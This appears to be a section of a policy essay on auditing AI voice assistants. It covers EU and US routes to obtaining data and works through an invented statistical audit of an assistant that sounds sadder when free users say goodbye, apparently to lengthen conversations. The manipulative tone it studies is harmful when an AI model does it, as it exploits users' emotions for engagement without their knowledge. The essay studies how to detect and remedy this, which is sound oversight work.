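In Europe, the AI Office can demand access to an AI system, as described earlier, but independent researchers have to use a different law. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The detailed rules for these requests have applied since 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Reading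 the European Commission’s Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40* reports that a draft of the rules listed A/B test results among the data researchers could request. There is a second route for data that are already public, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán.

This route will soon apply, at least in part, to one major voice assistant, ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the EU classed it as a very large online search engine. It has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing risks to users' mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the classification rests on ChatGPT's search function, and it is unclear how far the duties extend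 to ordinary chat. They see a case for treating chat as a related system whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Voice conversations would presumably raise the same question.

Researchers may not get the records even with a clear legal right to them. If a platform objects to a request, neither the researchers nor the regulator can easily check whether the objection is justified, as Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* points out. The right also covers only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so an insurer's sales assistant would almost certainly be too small.

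In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer questions without accusing them of wrongdoing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025), the FTC issued one set of orders on 11 September 2025. It asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and xAI, how they make money from users' engagement and how their chatbots generate replies, among other things. The inquiry concerns children and doesn't single out voice, but the FTC could use a similar order to ask about rewards for tone of voice in training. Outside auditors would see the answers only if the FTC published them.

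### A worked example: the sadder goodbye

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an auditor suspects that an assistant sounds sadder when users say goodbye. Longer conversations bring the company more advertising revenue from free users, but no extra revenue from subscribers, who pay a fixed fee.

In every conversation, the simulated user rearranges an appointment. The user then either says goodbye or mentions having another question, and in both cases asks the assistant to confirm the new time. The auditor keeps only replies that consist of the sentence "Your appointment has moved to Thursday at ten", and collects 400 for each ending on free accounts and the same number on paid ones. Ten listeners, who don't know which ending they are hearing, rate how sad each recording sounds from 1 to 7, and the auditor averages their ratings. These are the results for the free accounts.

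| Measure (invented data) | Goodbye minus question | Standard deviation | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | −40 cents | 120 cents | Below 0.0001 |
| Speed | −3% | 10% | Below 0.0001 |
| Length of pauses | +10 ms | 100 ms | 0.16 |
| Loudness | −0.1 dB | 2 dB | 0.48 |
| Energy at high frequencies | −0.5 dB | 3 dB | 0.018 |
| Sadness heard by listeners | +0.30 points | 0.8 points | Below 0.0001 |

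The auditor planned four comparisons: cheerful versus sad users, goodbyes versus questions, hesitant versus willing buyers, and the goodbye effect on free versus paid accounts. With six measures each, that makes 24 tests, which would carry a 71% risk of at least one false positive if they were independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving about 0.002. The results for pitch, speed and sadness are still significant at this threshold, but the drop in high-frequency energy, which would have been significant as a single test, is not.

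The assistant sounds sadder at goodbyes mainly on free accounts, where the company gains from longer conversations. On paid accounts, it sounds only 0.02 points sadder, and the gap between the two account types is 0.28 points (*p* = 0.0005). This gap makes ordinary politeness a less likely explanation, although people often sound a little sorry when they part. Another innocent explanation is that free accounts may run on an older model that has always sounded like this.

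The auditor then runs the trial with 3,200 people. Half hear the goodbye recording from the free accounts, and half hear the same sentence from a conversation that continued. The first group stays 6 seconds longer on average (95% interval 1.8 to 10.2). Its average mood is 1 point lower on a 100-point scale, but the interval runs from 2.4 points lower to 0.4 points higher. Afterwards, 5% of the first group and 4% of the second describe the voice as sad. The difference is barely audible, since separate listeners who hear both recordings pick the sadder one 58% of the time.

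These results would support the claim that the tone keeps people talking and that few of them notice it, but would not establish that it makes them sad. A regulator might then find in the company's records that both types of account use the same model, and that the company chose the free version's voice after an A/B test in which that voice lengthened conversations. That would be strong evidence that the company chose the tone for its effect. If the free accounts instead ran on an older model, the case for a motive would be much weaker, though users would still be staying longer because of the voice.

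To clear the company, the auditor must show that any difference in tone is too small to matter. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small or careless audit would also find none. The auditor should decide in advance how small is too small to matter, ideally from evidence about how large a change of tone must be to affect people. If the limit is 0.2 points of sadness in either direction, the company passes when the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. This keeps the risk of wrongly clearing it to 5%. For the paid accounts, the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.11, so they pass.

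Clearing a company takes more data than many audits collect. An assistant whose tone didn't change at all would have a 94% chance of passing with 400 recordings per ending, but only a 61% chance with 200. A pass would apply only to this version of the assistant, in this situation, on new accounts.

### Personal histories, silent updates and private voices

Personalisation is the most serious obstacle for an auditor who relies on new accounts, because an assistant that remembers its users may sound different to someone it has talked to for months. The auditor could have simulated users build up a history first, but that takes time, and the histories would be artificial. Real users could donate recordings instead, but their conversations would differ in many ways, so the auditor could no longer hold the words fixed or vary one thing at a time.

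Donated recordings also contain voices that can identify people, and often details of their health or family problems. Michael and colleagues used only calls from patients who had consented at the start, and they cannot share the recordings. De Freitas and colleagues published their data and code, but ethics rules prevented them from sharing participants' chat transcripts. Such restrictions protect people but make it difficult for others, including the company under suspicion, to check the findings. An audit with simulated users largely avoids the problem because the only voices on the recordings are synthetic.

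Companies can also change an assistant without announcing it. An auditor who repeats the same few scripts every day would notice when the voice changes, and could analyse the recordings from before and after the change separately. But the company may replace the version the auditor tested before the results are out.

An assistant may say the same sentence differently each time, and this random variation can hide a real pattern or create a false one. Some models have a setting that makes their output more predictable, but Michael and colleagues left it at its normal level and ran every test three times, because identical repeats would have hidden the variation. For their larger dataset, they based the uncertainty estimates on whole calls rather than individual turns, since turns from the same call aren't independent. Similarly, an auditor who takes ten sentences from each of 40 conversations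 has much less evidence than one who samples 400 separate conversations.

The trial also raises an ethical problem, because participants who know that it concerns a sad voice will listen for one. Researchers can ask for consent to a study of voice assistants, say that some details will be withheld until the end, and then explain the purpose and let people withdraw their data. This is more than Facebook did in its experiment on emotional posts. A few seconds of a slightly sad voice are unlikely to harm most people, but researchers should exclude anyone in a crisis and keep to tones that the product already uses.

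### Remedies

A neutral-voice setting would let users avoid the influence without waiting for an audit. Even a flat voice can convey emotion, so the most practical definition of "neutral" is a tone that doesn't depend on the user's mood, account or purchases. The voice could still be friendly, and an auditor could use the comparisons in step 3 to check that its tone doesn't vary with these factors. The setting should be optional because some users value features it would remove, such as a gentler voice when they are upset.

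Companies could also disclose which signals affect the assistant's voice, such as the user's own tone or subscription status, and whether they chose the voice for its effect on sales or the length of conversations. A general statement such as "Our assistant adapts to you" would give users very little information. Few users would read a more detailed notice, but auditors could test its specific claims, and a company that made a false claim could face action under consumer law.

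Stored audio samples would let auditors detect unannounced changes in an assistant's tone. With every release, the company would generate the same few hundred sentences in the same scripted situations and deposit the recordings with a regulator or another independent body. The samples would contain no users' voices, so there would be little reason to keep them secret, and researchers could use them to measure how the tone had changed over the years. A company might make the samples more neutral than the product, so auditors could compare them with recordings from ordinary accounts made in the same week.
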